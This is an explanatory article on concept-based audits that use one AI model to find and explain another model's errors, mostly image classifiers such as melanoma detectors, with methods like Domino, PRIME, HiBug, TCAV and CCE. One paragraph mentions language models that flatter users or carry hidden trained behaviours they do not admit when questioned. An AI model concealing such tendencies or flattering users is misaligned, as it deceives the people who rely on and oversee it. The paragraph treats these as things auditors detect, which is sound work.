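# Using AI to Debug AI: Concept-Based Audits and the Failures They Find and Miss

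## What does it mean to use one AI model to debug another?

A concept-based audit, or concept audit, uses one AI model to help explain, in terms people understand, when and why another makes mistakes. Much of the early work concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. A melanoma classifier, for example, takes a close-up photograph of a mole and returns the probability that it is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe on 130 moles and melanomas, each photographed with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The classifier correctly classified 90 of the 107 benign moles when the skin was unmarked, but only 49 when it was marked with ink.

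The researchers in that experiment had the ink in mind before they began, but a developer more often has a folder of misclassified pictures and no idea what to suspect. An auditor's job is to go through the folder and produce a phrase that names a possible cause, such as "purple ink marking". MONET, a dermatology tool, can attach such phrases to pictures. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, a news article from the computer science school at the University of Washington, the tool learned from more than 100,000 skin images with accompanying text and can score how well a medical term matches a new image. When its developers ran it over a public archive of more than 70,000 images, they found that lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign, because doctors had often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to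 be harmless. A classifier trained on that archive could learn to treat a sticker as evidence that a lesion is benign.

### Why the average hides the failure

Including the 23 melanomas, the classifier in the ink experiment judged 112 of 130 lesions (86%) correctly without ink and 72 (55%) with it. If one in twenty photographs in a hospital's test set showed ink, overall accuracy would be 84.6% instead of 86.2%, a drop that would look like chance variation.

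The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a subtler summary score, does little better. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign mole, and ink lowered it only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the melanoma scores but mostly preserved the order of the lesions. More benign moles crossed the fixed threshold above which the device reports melanoma, but AUC does not depend on that threshold.

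Medical researchers call it hidden stratification when a single label covers several groups that differ in appearance and clinical meaning, and a model does well on some and badly on others. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, and both central and peripheral ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Where a hospital has recorded age, sex or scanner type, a developer can look for weak groups by breaking down the results by those attributes. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always match the recorded attributes. If nobody recorded which photographs contain ink, this breakdown won't reveal a problem with ink, so a concept audit adds the missing attributes.

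### The basic terms

The target model, or target, is the model whose errors are being investigated. The auditor is the AI model or agent that investigates the target and reports its findings in human-readable form. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "purple ink marking" in a photograph or "flatters the user" in a chatbot's reply.

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a property and on which the target fails unusually often. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, turn "unusually often" into an inequality. Take the target's average performance over a whole set of images, and its performance on only those images that a given sentence describes. The sentence describes a failure mode if

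performance on the described images < average performance − β,

where β is a margin that the user picks. In the imaginary hospital above, "a mole with purple ink beside it" has an accuracy of 55.4% against an average of 84.6%, so it counts as a failure mode for any β below about 29 percentage points. A larger β keeps only the graver failures. The inequality contains no reference to causes, and that matters further on.

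Many error slices arise from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't a sound basis for the prediction. The researchers in the ink study suspected a correlation of this kind. Surgeons mark suspicious lesions with ink, so ink may have been more common in the classifier's training pictures of melanoma.

Real spurious correlations are hard to use for testing an auditor because nobody knows for certain which ones a model has learned. Researchers therefore plant faults in a target model on purpose. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) trained classifiers to tell five kinds of animal apart, using training pictures with a planted correlation. In one case every dog stood in snow, so the classifier tended to reject dogs without snow. The team then showed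 their method one misclassified picture at a time and checked whether it listed the planted concept among its top three explanations. Over 20 classifiers with planted faults, it did so for 95% of the pictures on average, compared with 4% for a control classifier with no planted fault, shown the same pictures. None of the test pictures contained the planted concept, so a method that merely noticed its absence, regardless of what the classifier had learned, would have scored as well on the control. A fault is easier to find than most real ones when every training picture of the affected class contains the planted concept, but the team reports that the method also detected weaker correlations.

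### How a model scores a phrase against a picture

An auditor that works with images needs a way to tell whether a picture contains a given feature, such as purple ink. Many auditors use an image-text model, which places images and phrases in one numerical space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP. It has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The developers trained the networks on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch contains about a billion possible image-text combinations, of which only 32,768 are genuine pairs. Training adjusted both networks so that the vectors of genuine pairs point in similar directions and those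 of false pairs do not. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To score "purple ink marking" against a photograph, an auditor encodes both and computes the cosine similarity of their vectors.

The result is a relative score, so an auditor can compare scores across pictures or phrases but can learn little from a single one. Csurka and colleagues found that their sentences and images had an average similarity of only about 0.17, and they counted a sentence as describing a group of images only if it scored above 0.25. The auditor also can't detect differences that the image-text model never learned, which is the reason for training a specialized one on dermatology.

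### Where the model looked, and what it saw

Before concept audits, the usual way to examine an image classifier was a saliency map, a heatmap that scores how much each pixel influenced one prediction. As *CRAFT* (2022) points out, such a map shows which parts of the image mattered but not what the model detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird classification usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so a reader cannot tell whether colour, texture or the shape of the beak determined the prediction.

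Heatmaps pointed to the markings in the ink experiment because ink sits in a definite place, but many medical concepts don't. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues give "multiple colors of pigment" as an example of a concept that overlaps with others or spreads across the image.

### Three jobs for an auditor

An auditor may start from errors already collected and describe what they have in common. The method of Csurka and colleagues does this by separating the pictures the target is confident about from the rest, clustering each group by similarity, and looking for sentences that fit a low-confidence cluster but not the closest high-confidence one. This comparison makes the description useful, because without it the best sentence for a cluster of misread moles might be "a photograph of a mole". Once the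 auditor has the target's results, this kind of audit needs no further access to the target.

The auditor can also run experiments on the target by making or finding new inputs, feeding them in and checking the output. DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to alter a photograph of a lesion until a classifier's prediction changed, while keeping the altered version as close to the original as possible. Two dermatologists then recorded how the "benign" and "malignant" versions differed. Across five classifiers, the differences included pigmentation, which dermatologists also use, as well as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. In this audit AI ran the experiment and people described the differences, but in others an AI model does both.

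Language models require a third kind of work, because many of their possible failures never appear as a wrong label on a test item. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may answer every factual question correctly. An auditor can question the target, vary the wording and circumstances, and compare the replies. It can also read the target's past conversations, its written reasoning or, if the target is an agent that uses software tools, the log of its actions. Questioning may miss a hidden behaviour, which is a tendency trained into the target that it does not admit to when asked. Problems in a log can also be hard to find, because the log may be very long and the step that reveals the problem may look routine.

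### From supplied concepts to hypotheses

In the first concept methods, people chose the concepts. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To represent "stripes", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, passes them through the target model and records the activity in one of its inner layers. A simple linear classifier finds a boundary between the two sets of recordings, and the direction at right angles to that boundary represents "stripes". Abid and colleagues later built on this method by nudging the target's inner activity along such directions. If a classifier had mistaken a zebra for an African hunting dog, and a nudge towards "stripes" corrected the answer, then missing or faint stripes were a possible explanation for the mistake. Their library held 170 concepts, most with 100 positive and 100 negative example pictures, and the method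 needed access to the target's internals.

Image-text models removed most of that labour from 2021 on. An auditor could now define a new concept with a phrase instead of 200 pictures, and so could try thousands. Csurka and colleagues list several approaches that followed, including one that captions misclassified pictures and extracts the recurring keywords, and others that use a text-to-image model to produce test pictures on demand. In their own method, people or a large language model can write the candidate sentences, but the list still has to exist before the search starts, which they acknowledge is a practical limitation.

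Agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, loosen that constraint. An agent can look at some errors, propose an explanation that nobody had listed, obtain images that would confirm or refute it, and then revise the explanation. Its explanations can draw on its whole vocabulary, which also leaves more room for explanations that are plausible but wrong.

### Three claims in one sentence

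"This classifier fails because of purple ink" can carry three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the target model fails more often on pictures that contain ink. A count can establish this association, which is all that the inequality of Csurka and colleagues expresses. But if the inked photographs all came from one clinic with an unusual camera, the count would be the same even if the camera, not the ink, caused the errors.

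The claim that the ink causes the errors is stronger and requires a counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes one concept while holding the rest as fixed as possible. The ink experiment comes close to this ideal because it compared each lesion with and without ink. A second test, in which the researchers cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion, isolated the ink less well. The share of benign moles correctly cleared rose to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for unmarked, uncropped photographs, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink.

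When concepts tend to occur together, it is risky to infer from an association that one of them causes a model's output. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect blue-whitish veil, one of the signs on a dermatologist's checklist. They then audited it with generated images in which they strengthened or weakened one sign at a time. The audit pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation instead of veil. The training pictures with high and low veil scores turned out to differ far more in blood vessels than in veil, so the classifier had learned something other than what its label described. When the team trained new classifiers for four other signs, using pairs of pictures that differed in the chosen sign but were otherwise closely matched, the audit identified the right sign in all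 16 cases. They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and some of these still gave statistically significant responses. A significant response is therefore poor evidence of cause until someone has compared its size with the responses of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

The third claim, usually unstated, is that the target has no other serious failure. A developer who removes the ink problem and releases the classifier is relying on this claim. No test of ink can support it, because it concerns everything the auditor did not name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes how several methods can miss the same fault. Breaking down results by recorded attributes cannot reveal an image property that no one recorded. Grouping images by a network's internal representation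 may also miss it, because training pushes networks to disregard such nuisance properties.

A concept missing from the library can also mislead. When Abid and colleagues left out the concept they had planted, the method returned concepts that resembled it or tended to appear alongside it. These are a useful hint if the reader knows the right concept is missing, but otherwise they amount to a false diagnosis. Some failures occur only when two concepts appear together, such as ink on dark skin. A library of 170 concepts contains 14,365 pairs, and an ordinary test set will have few or no pictures of many of them.

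## How does an auditor find the pattern in a model's errors?

An auditor that works from labelled test data has each image, its correct label and the target's prediction. It can list the errors by comparing the labels with the predictions. Finding what the errors have in common is harder, and researchers have tried two ways. One is to group the errors by similarity and then look for a phrase that fits each group. The other is to attach tags such as "ink" or "dark background" to every image, including those the target got right, and then check which tags go with a high error rate. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls these approaches "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice".

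### Grouping the errors first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the best-known grouping method, which was also the first that could put a name to the groups it found. It begins by encoding the test images with an image-text model such as CLIP, which tends to place similar images close together. A clustering procedure then divides the images into groups. It treats each group as a cloud in the vector space, with a centre and a spread, and gives each group its own typical mix of correct labels and predictions. For an image with vector z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the fit with group j is

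P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

P(j) is the group's share of the data, and the other terms are the probabilities of that vector, label and prediction within the group. The user picks the exponent γ. If γ is zero, the procedure groups images by appearance alone. A high γ makes it group images with the same kind of mistake, such as benign moles that the target classified as malignant, even when they look less alike.

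To name a group of images, Domino averages their vectors and subtracts the average vector of the class that most of them belong to. The difference should point towards whatever sets the group apart from the rest of its class. Domino then searches several thousand phrases and returns the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that difference.

The team tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did markedly worse. They produced the slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, correlating the label with another attribute, or corrupting some of a subclass's labels. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the photographs, the team also checked the names Domino gave the slices. The right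 word or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on how the team had produced the slice.

The best method of 2022 therefore missed most of the slices. On photographs where the slice came from a correlation, Domino's clustering even did worse than the crude method of sorting images by correct label and prediction. This is probably because the errors in each sorted group are already mostly of one kind. If a classifier has learned to take sky as a sign of birds, most of the images it wrongly labels as birds will be pictures of empty sky, so they need no further clustering.

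### Can people read the groups?

Domino's names depend on its phrase list, and a person looking at the same pictures might do better. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such groups lead people to correct hypotheses. The target model reports which objects appear in photographs of everyday scenes. They showed each of 15 computer science students, all with some machine learning experience, 12 groups of 20 photographs. All the photographs in a group contained the same object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, and red borders marked the ones where the target had missed it. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of errors. For each group, the student described where the target fails and selected the photographs that fitted the description.

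The researchers then used CLIP to search for photographs that matched each description, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the target's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the target's overall accuracy for that object. The students had produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136.

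Of the hypotheses that students formed from Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino's groups helped, but more than a quarter of the resulting hypotheses were wrong, and the students had no good way of telling which. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the description matched at least 15 of the group's 20 photographs (60%, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms). Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, while for 30% they gave three different ones.

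Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people by favouring errors. Suppose a target misses some stop signs in snow. A grouping algorithm can collect those photographs and leave out the snowy ones that the target got right. The target then appears to have a problem with snow, even if it handles snow as well as any other weather. Nobody can work out an error rate from failures alone. The remedy is to find other images that fit the description, including ones the target got right, and count the errors, as the researchers did.

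A person can also step in earlier, while the groups are still forming. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied toxic online comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. They found that an algorithm could learn to recognise a group, or slice, about as well from labels on 2% of the comments as from labels on all of them, provided it selected for labelling the comments it classified with the least confidence.

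### Why similar images may share no nameable property

Grouping methods assume that images with common properties lie close together in the vector space. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) tested this assumption on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 human-readable attributes. Pairs of faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time, and pairs that shared at least seven were farther apart 25% of the time. These figures would be close to 0% if distance reflected shared attributes well, and 50% if distance had nothing to do with them.

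The vectors reflect shared properties only loosely. A cluster of misclassified faces will include some that lack the relevant property and exclude others that have it, and no phrase will describe such a mixture well. An automatic search returns a phrase anyway, and *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu) cites "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example.

Both teams concluded that an auditor should start with descriptive tags and use them to group the images. Every image in the group "ink" then shows ink, apart from tagging mistakes, so the description fits from the start. The auditor can then count errors to find out whether the target does badly on the group.

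### Tagging first, then counting

The basic quantity is

error rate with the concept − error rate without it.

*Domino* formally defines a slice by the same comparison. Csurka and colleagues instead compare a group with the overall average, which makes the gap somewhat smaller because that average includes the group.

An invented example shows how the counting works and how it can mislead. A target model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs of moles. A tagging model has recorded whether each photograph shows ink and whether it has a dark background. The table gives the number of errors in each group.

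| | Dark background | No dark background | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ink** | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| **No ink** | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 66 of 840 (7.9%) | 68 of 920 (7.4%) |
| **All** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

For ink, the difference is 40% − 7.4%, or 32.6 percentage points. For a dark background, it is 20% − 8.9%, or 11.1 points. An auditor that checks one tag at a time would report both. But the target got only 2 of the 80 dark photographs without ink wrong, a lower error rate than on photographs with neither feature. The other 18 of the 20 errors on dark photographs were on the few that also show ink. Ink raises the error rate by itself, and raises it far more against a dark background, but a dark background without ink does not raise it. A developer who trusted the single-tag result might spend weeks collecting dark photographs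 that the target already handles well.

PRIME searches for such combinations automatically. A tagging model called Recognize Anything first lists what it detects in each image. PRIME treats each class separately because the same tag can have opposite effects, as when water in the background makes a waterbird easier to recognise and a landbird harder. It drops rare tags and checks every combination of up to four of the rest. A combination counts as a failure mode if the target's accuracy on it is well below the class average and dropping any one tag from the combination raises accuracy clearly. For pairs, "clearly" usually means at least 10 percentage points. Ink on a dark background easily meets this second condition, since accuracy rises from 10% to 60% without "dark background" and to 80% without "ink".

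In one real case, the target classified 86% of ape pictures correctly but only 42% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". Rezaei and colleagues repeated the count on images the search had not used. Accuracy was 41% when all three tags were required, 55% to 56% when any two were, and 69% to 73% when only one was. Checking the tags one at a time would not have revealed how bad the combination was. The tags still need some interpretation because, as the team acknowledges, a tag such as "white" may refer to the animal or to something behind it.

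HiBug, which appeared in the same year, adds a rough diagnosis. ChatGPT proposes attributes that might matter for the task, such as hair colour or gender for a classifier that detects lipstick, and BLIP, an image-text model, fills them in for each picture. When HiBug finds a group of pictures that the audited model often gets wrong, it checks for two causes. If the training set contains few pictures of that kind, HiBug reports a rare case. If the model's predictions closely follow an attribute, such as "no lipstick" whenever the picture shows a man, HiBug reports a spurious correlation.

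Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on the benchmark that came with Domino. Among 457 problems with a strong planted correlation, HiBug named the exact feature or a synonym in 73%, and in 85% it at least found the right attribute, for instance by reporting "female" where the answer was "male". These figures look much better than Domino's, but Domino's developers also tested it on weaker correlations, which these figures exclude.

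### The cost of trying many combinations

A vocabulary of 500 tags contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples. HiBug2, the successor to HiBug, speeds up the search by skipping combinations that must have fewer than ten images. Photographs that show both ink and a dark background cannot outnumber those that show ink, so if a combination has fewer than ten images, every longer combination that contains it does too. For combinations of four attributes, Chen and colleagues measured a 510-fold speed-up over checking each one separately.

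The other problem is chance, and speed doesn't help with it. A statistical test at the 5% level flags a difference if one at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time when the concept has no effect, so about one in twenty irrelevant tags will pass. An auditor that tests 500 irrelevant tags will still report about 25 of them. If it tests every pair of those tags, it will report more than 6,000. Each false finding comes with a readable phrase, and a developer can think up an explanation for almost any of them.

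One remedy is a minimum group size, because error rates fluctuate most in small groups. If a target model gets 10% of images wrong and a search reports any group with an error rate at least 20 percentage points higher, about 7% of random groups of ten images will qualify by luck, compared with about 0.2% of random groups of 30. But a minimum size can also remove real findings. In the invented example, only 20 photographs showed ink on a dark background. HiBug2's minimum of ten would keep that group. Rezaei and colleagues used a minimum of 30 in one of their searches, and with that setting the auditor would report ink alone and miss the combination of ink and a dark background, which had a 90% error rate.

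Another remedy is to search one part of the data and repeat the count in another, as in the ape example. A difference that arose by luck will usually shrink or vanish in the second part. Rezaei and colleagues found fewer failure modes when they required larger groups and larger drops in accuracy, but the ones they found held up better on new images. The second part stops protecting against chance if an agent keeps revising its hypotheses after looking at the results there, because that part has then become part of the search.

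The auditor can also make the test stricter. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 500 tags must pass at 0.01%. This makes even one false finding unlikely but discards many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the 500 p-values (each the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.01%, the second with 0.02%, and so on. The auditor reports every tag up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the reported findings will be false on average.

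None of these remedies would have ruled out the dark background in the invented example once there was enough data. Its p-value of about 0.04% is above the Bonferroni limit for 500 tags, but would fall below it in a test set twice the size with the same proportions. The difference is real, so a second sample would show it too. But it is misleading because another concept accounts for it, and the auditor can discover this only by examining the two concepts together.

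Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on three classifiers that had to distinguish five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three attributes as an error slice if accuracy on it was at least 20 points below overall accuracy. They found 1,086 slices for ResNet18, a small and fairly old classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. One ResNet18 slice suggested that the model confuses white teddy bears that aren't holding anything with polar bears. A list of a thousand slices is too long to act on, and many of them must overlap. Because the criterion is a fixed margin, some of the smallest slices may also have met it by chance.

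A developer can learn more by comparing the lists of several models. For four models that locate cars and pedestrians in street scenes, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. Chen and colleagues infer that the street-scene models fail on images that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' failures have more to do with their training data. If so, a slice that appears on only one model's list is more likely to indicate a fault in that model than a slice that appears on all of them.

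### Testing whole sentences

Tags don't record the relations between things. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" fit a bicycle behind a person, but also a person behind a bicycle. The difference matters when a model has to find every bicycle in a picture, because the bicycle is partly hidden only in the first case.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, therefore replaced tags with sentences. A language model receives a description of the target's task and writes down situations in which such a model might fail, for example "bicycle lying on the ground". To catch peculiarities of the dataset, a second model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The second model then looks at each object in the test data, including those the target missed or imagined, and answers yes or no to whether the hypothesis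 applies. Instead of the bare answer, the program uses the numerical scores, z, that the model gives to the two words:

match = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Each object gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the hypothesis. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the target should make more errors on objects with higher scores. The program discards objects that score below 0.5, sorts the rest by score, and slides a window along the sorted list. In each window it fits a straight line to score and error, and it keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line rises by more than a set amount. In the team's examples, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. Very distant cars failed it because the errors did not rise consistently, even though they sound like an obvious weakness. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to decide.

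Picking the steepest of many windows, some with as few as five objects, makes a chance result more likely. The team also tried a rank correlation test, which measures whether match and error rise together across the list. It did about as well, and its results remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so chance probably explains little of the outcome.

To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark from more than 12,000 public images. Three computer vision specialists studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 recurring kinds of failure. Annotators spent a total of 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions. The main measure was precision at 10, which is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked objects for a known slice that belong to that slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. When the researchers counted only the top five objects and gave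 HiBug2 the same language model as GH-ESD, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.78 for GH-ESD and 0.77 for HiBug2.

The two methods differed more in the length and quality of their lists. GH-ESD produced 102 one-sentence hypotheses, which a developer can read in a few minutes. Of these, 74% related to a known slice, and together they covered 90% of the known slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. Of these, 36% related to a known slice, and together they covered 71% of the known slices.

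Zhang and colleagues made the benchmark easier than real data by replacing the target's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the defined slices. Real test sets contain many such errors, which can lead to false findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged whether each one related to a known slice.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Precision at 10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses the model wrote from the task description, and 0.21 with only those drawn from the images. Language models' training data contains a lot about why a bicycle is hard to see at night, but their hypotheses may be much less useful for images from, say, a factory's inspection line.

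### Where the words come from

An auditor can only report patterns that its vocabulary can express. In *VCR*, Xu, Dhanani and colleagues planted errors in 1,713 slices of object-detection data and compared their method with Domino. VCR did far better on slices defined by object size or shape, because its attributes included both and Domino had nothing equivalent. On slices defined by an object's surroundings, such as "person next to water", its advantage in precision ranged from almost nothing to 0.17, depending on the dataset. Both methods did poorly on slices defined by object colour, which neither vocabulary captured well.

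The simplest vocabulary is a fixed list, as in Domino. The auditor's developers can check the list in advance. In a specialist field, they can take it from experts, as with the dermatological terms that MONET scores.

A language model can write the list of attributes instead. For the lipstick classifier, HiBug asked ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance. This kind of question mostly yields properties of the main object, so HiBug2 also asks about the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting. It shows GPT pairs of pictures from the dataset and has it list how they differ, and it asks which features could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. It also proposes combinations of attributes that are missing from the test set, so that a developer can collect examples of them.

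The vocabulary can also come from the images, with names added afterwards. VCR cuts each picture into segments and clusters similar segments across the dataset, typically into 500 concepts. It then matches each cluster with the nearest word from a list. Because it records which concepts are missing as well as which are present, it can describe failures such as those on cars whose wheels are out of view. For cars, one of the worst slices it found was "pole present, road absent". Engineers who looked at the pictures saw that the poles were blocking the view. The absent road had no obvious effect, and Xu and colleagues warn that some patterns their method finds are coincidences, which an expert is needed to identify.

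*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) goes further and uses a neural network to learn the concepts. This small network, a sparse autoencoder, turns each CLIP vector into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and learns to reconstruct the vector from that list. Because only a few numbers can be nonzero at a time, each tends to represent one recurring pattern, such as a beach or a turtle's shell. To name a pattern, the researchers collect the pictures in which its number is highest and have GPT-4o describe what the pictures share. The calculations don't use these names, so a wrong name would mislead readers without changing the statistics.

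ConceptScope then sorts the concepts for each class by how much they affect CLIP's confidence in that class. It measures the drop in confidence when the part of the picture containing a concept is covered, and also tests CLIP with only that part visible. Concepts with a large effect are treated as part of the object itself. If any other concept is unusually common in the class, ConceptScope reports it as a possible bias. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. This search uses the training pictures rather than the target's errors, so it can identify a correlation that a target might have learned, but can't show that a particular target has learned it.

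On NICO++, a benchmark with planted correlations between objects and backgrounds, ConceptScope's precision at 10 was 73% to 74%, depending on the strength of the correlation. Domino scored 24% there, and Zhang and colleagues report 64% to 69% for GH-ESD. Choi and Lim also compared how well their learned features and captions from two image-describing models detect concepts. The features did better on average, but the researchers had used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, an advantage the captions did not have. Scores were lowest for textures and facial emotions, which Choi and Lim attribute to gaps in what CLIP has learned. For medical images, they recommend training the autoencoder on pictures from that field and perhaps replacing CLIP with a more suitable model.

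## How can an auditor check that the concept it names causes the error?

An auditor that tags or groups images works only with the target's predictions and relies on another model, such as CLIP or GPT, to describe how the right predictions differ from the wrong ones. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such an explanation is disconnected from how the target decides. It can fit the errors and still be wrong about their cause, and it can pass on the biases of the model that wrote it. In one of their examples, a classifier had mistaken a group of women's faces for men's. Domino described the group as "man", which only repeats the mistake, and another method, Bias-to-Text, described it as "native".

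A hospital can still use such a description, for instance to keep inked photographs away from a target model that often misreads them. But a developer who wants to repair the target needs a counterfactual test. Researchers have run such tests by changing the concept inside the target, in the input picture, or in a layer of named concepts that they had built into the target beforehand.

### How strongly a class depends on a concept

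Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, worked inside the target. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses the concept directions described earlier, such as the one that represents "stripes" in a layer of the target. For a picture x, the sensitivity of the class "zebra" to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the activity of one layer for picture x, a list of numbers, and h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the score rises with each number in the list, and v is the direction of "stripes", scaled to length 1. Their dot product is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activity moves slightly towards "stripes". For example, if the layer had only two numbers, a gradient of (0.8, −0.3) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.48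 − 0.24 = 0.24, which is positive, so a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score for that picture.

The TCAV score extends this to the whole class:

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures).

If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The formula counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in 80% of them gets 0.8.

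Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore computed each direction many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5, the score expected of a concept with no particular connection to the class. This test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer. The concepts that passed in two widely used classifiers included "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons. Thirty pictures per concept, collected with a search engine, were enough to show that "arms" mattered for dumbbells.

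These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence, so the team also built a case in which they could work out the answer. They printed a one-word caption at the bottom of training pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on captions would do badly. All four still recognised cabs, and for each of them TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. People who looked at saliency maps of such networks had much more trouble telling whether the picture or the caption mattered.

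TCAV describes a class, so it explains errors only indirectly. One network the team examined grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, and it often graded mild cases (1) as moderate (2). TCAV showed that the network's "mild" score depended on a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for mild cases. Her suggestion is a sensible hypothesis about the errors, but the analysis didn't test whether less weight would correct any of them.

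### Which change would correct this mistake?

Abid and colleagues used the same kind of direction to explain single errors. Their method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), looks for a small set of concept changes that would make the target give the right answer. It does so by choosing a list of weights w, one for each concept, that minimises

L(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂, with w between w_min and w_max.

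b(x) is the activity that the misclassified picture x produces in the layer just before the output. C is the library of concept directions, so b(x) + wC is the same activity with some concepts added or taken away. The last part of the network, t, turns this into class probabilities, and the loss L is large when the correct label y gets a low probability. The α term penalizes the total size of the weights w, which drives most of them to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The β term discourages any very large weight.

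The limits w_min and w_max keep the changes realistic. A weight of 1 adds as much of a concept as the strongest example in the pictures that defined it, and the method can't add more. It also can't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent. Abid and colleagues showed why this matters with a classifier trained on dogs either in water or on a bed. When it failed to recognise a dog that was already in water, a simpler version of CCE without the limits attributed the error to the absence of both water and a bed. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

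CCE named the planted concept 95% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for dogs on grass to 100% in seven of the 20 scenarios. A version that tried one concept at a time averaged 91%. But for the classifier whose training dogs all appeared with chairs, that version found the chair in only 36% of the pictures, against 98% for the full method. Random guessing would have scored 2%, and the sensitivity S(x), applied to one picture at a time, scored 0.3%. Abid and colleagues point out that S(x) wasn't designed for single pictures. It measures the effect of a tiny change, and the concept with the largest such effect may not be the one that would correct a wrong answer.

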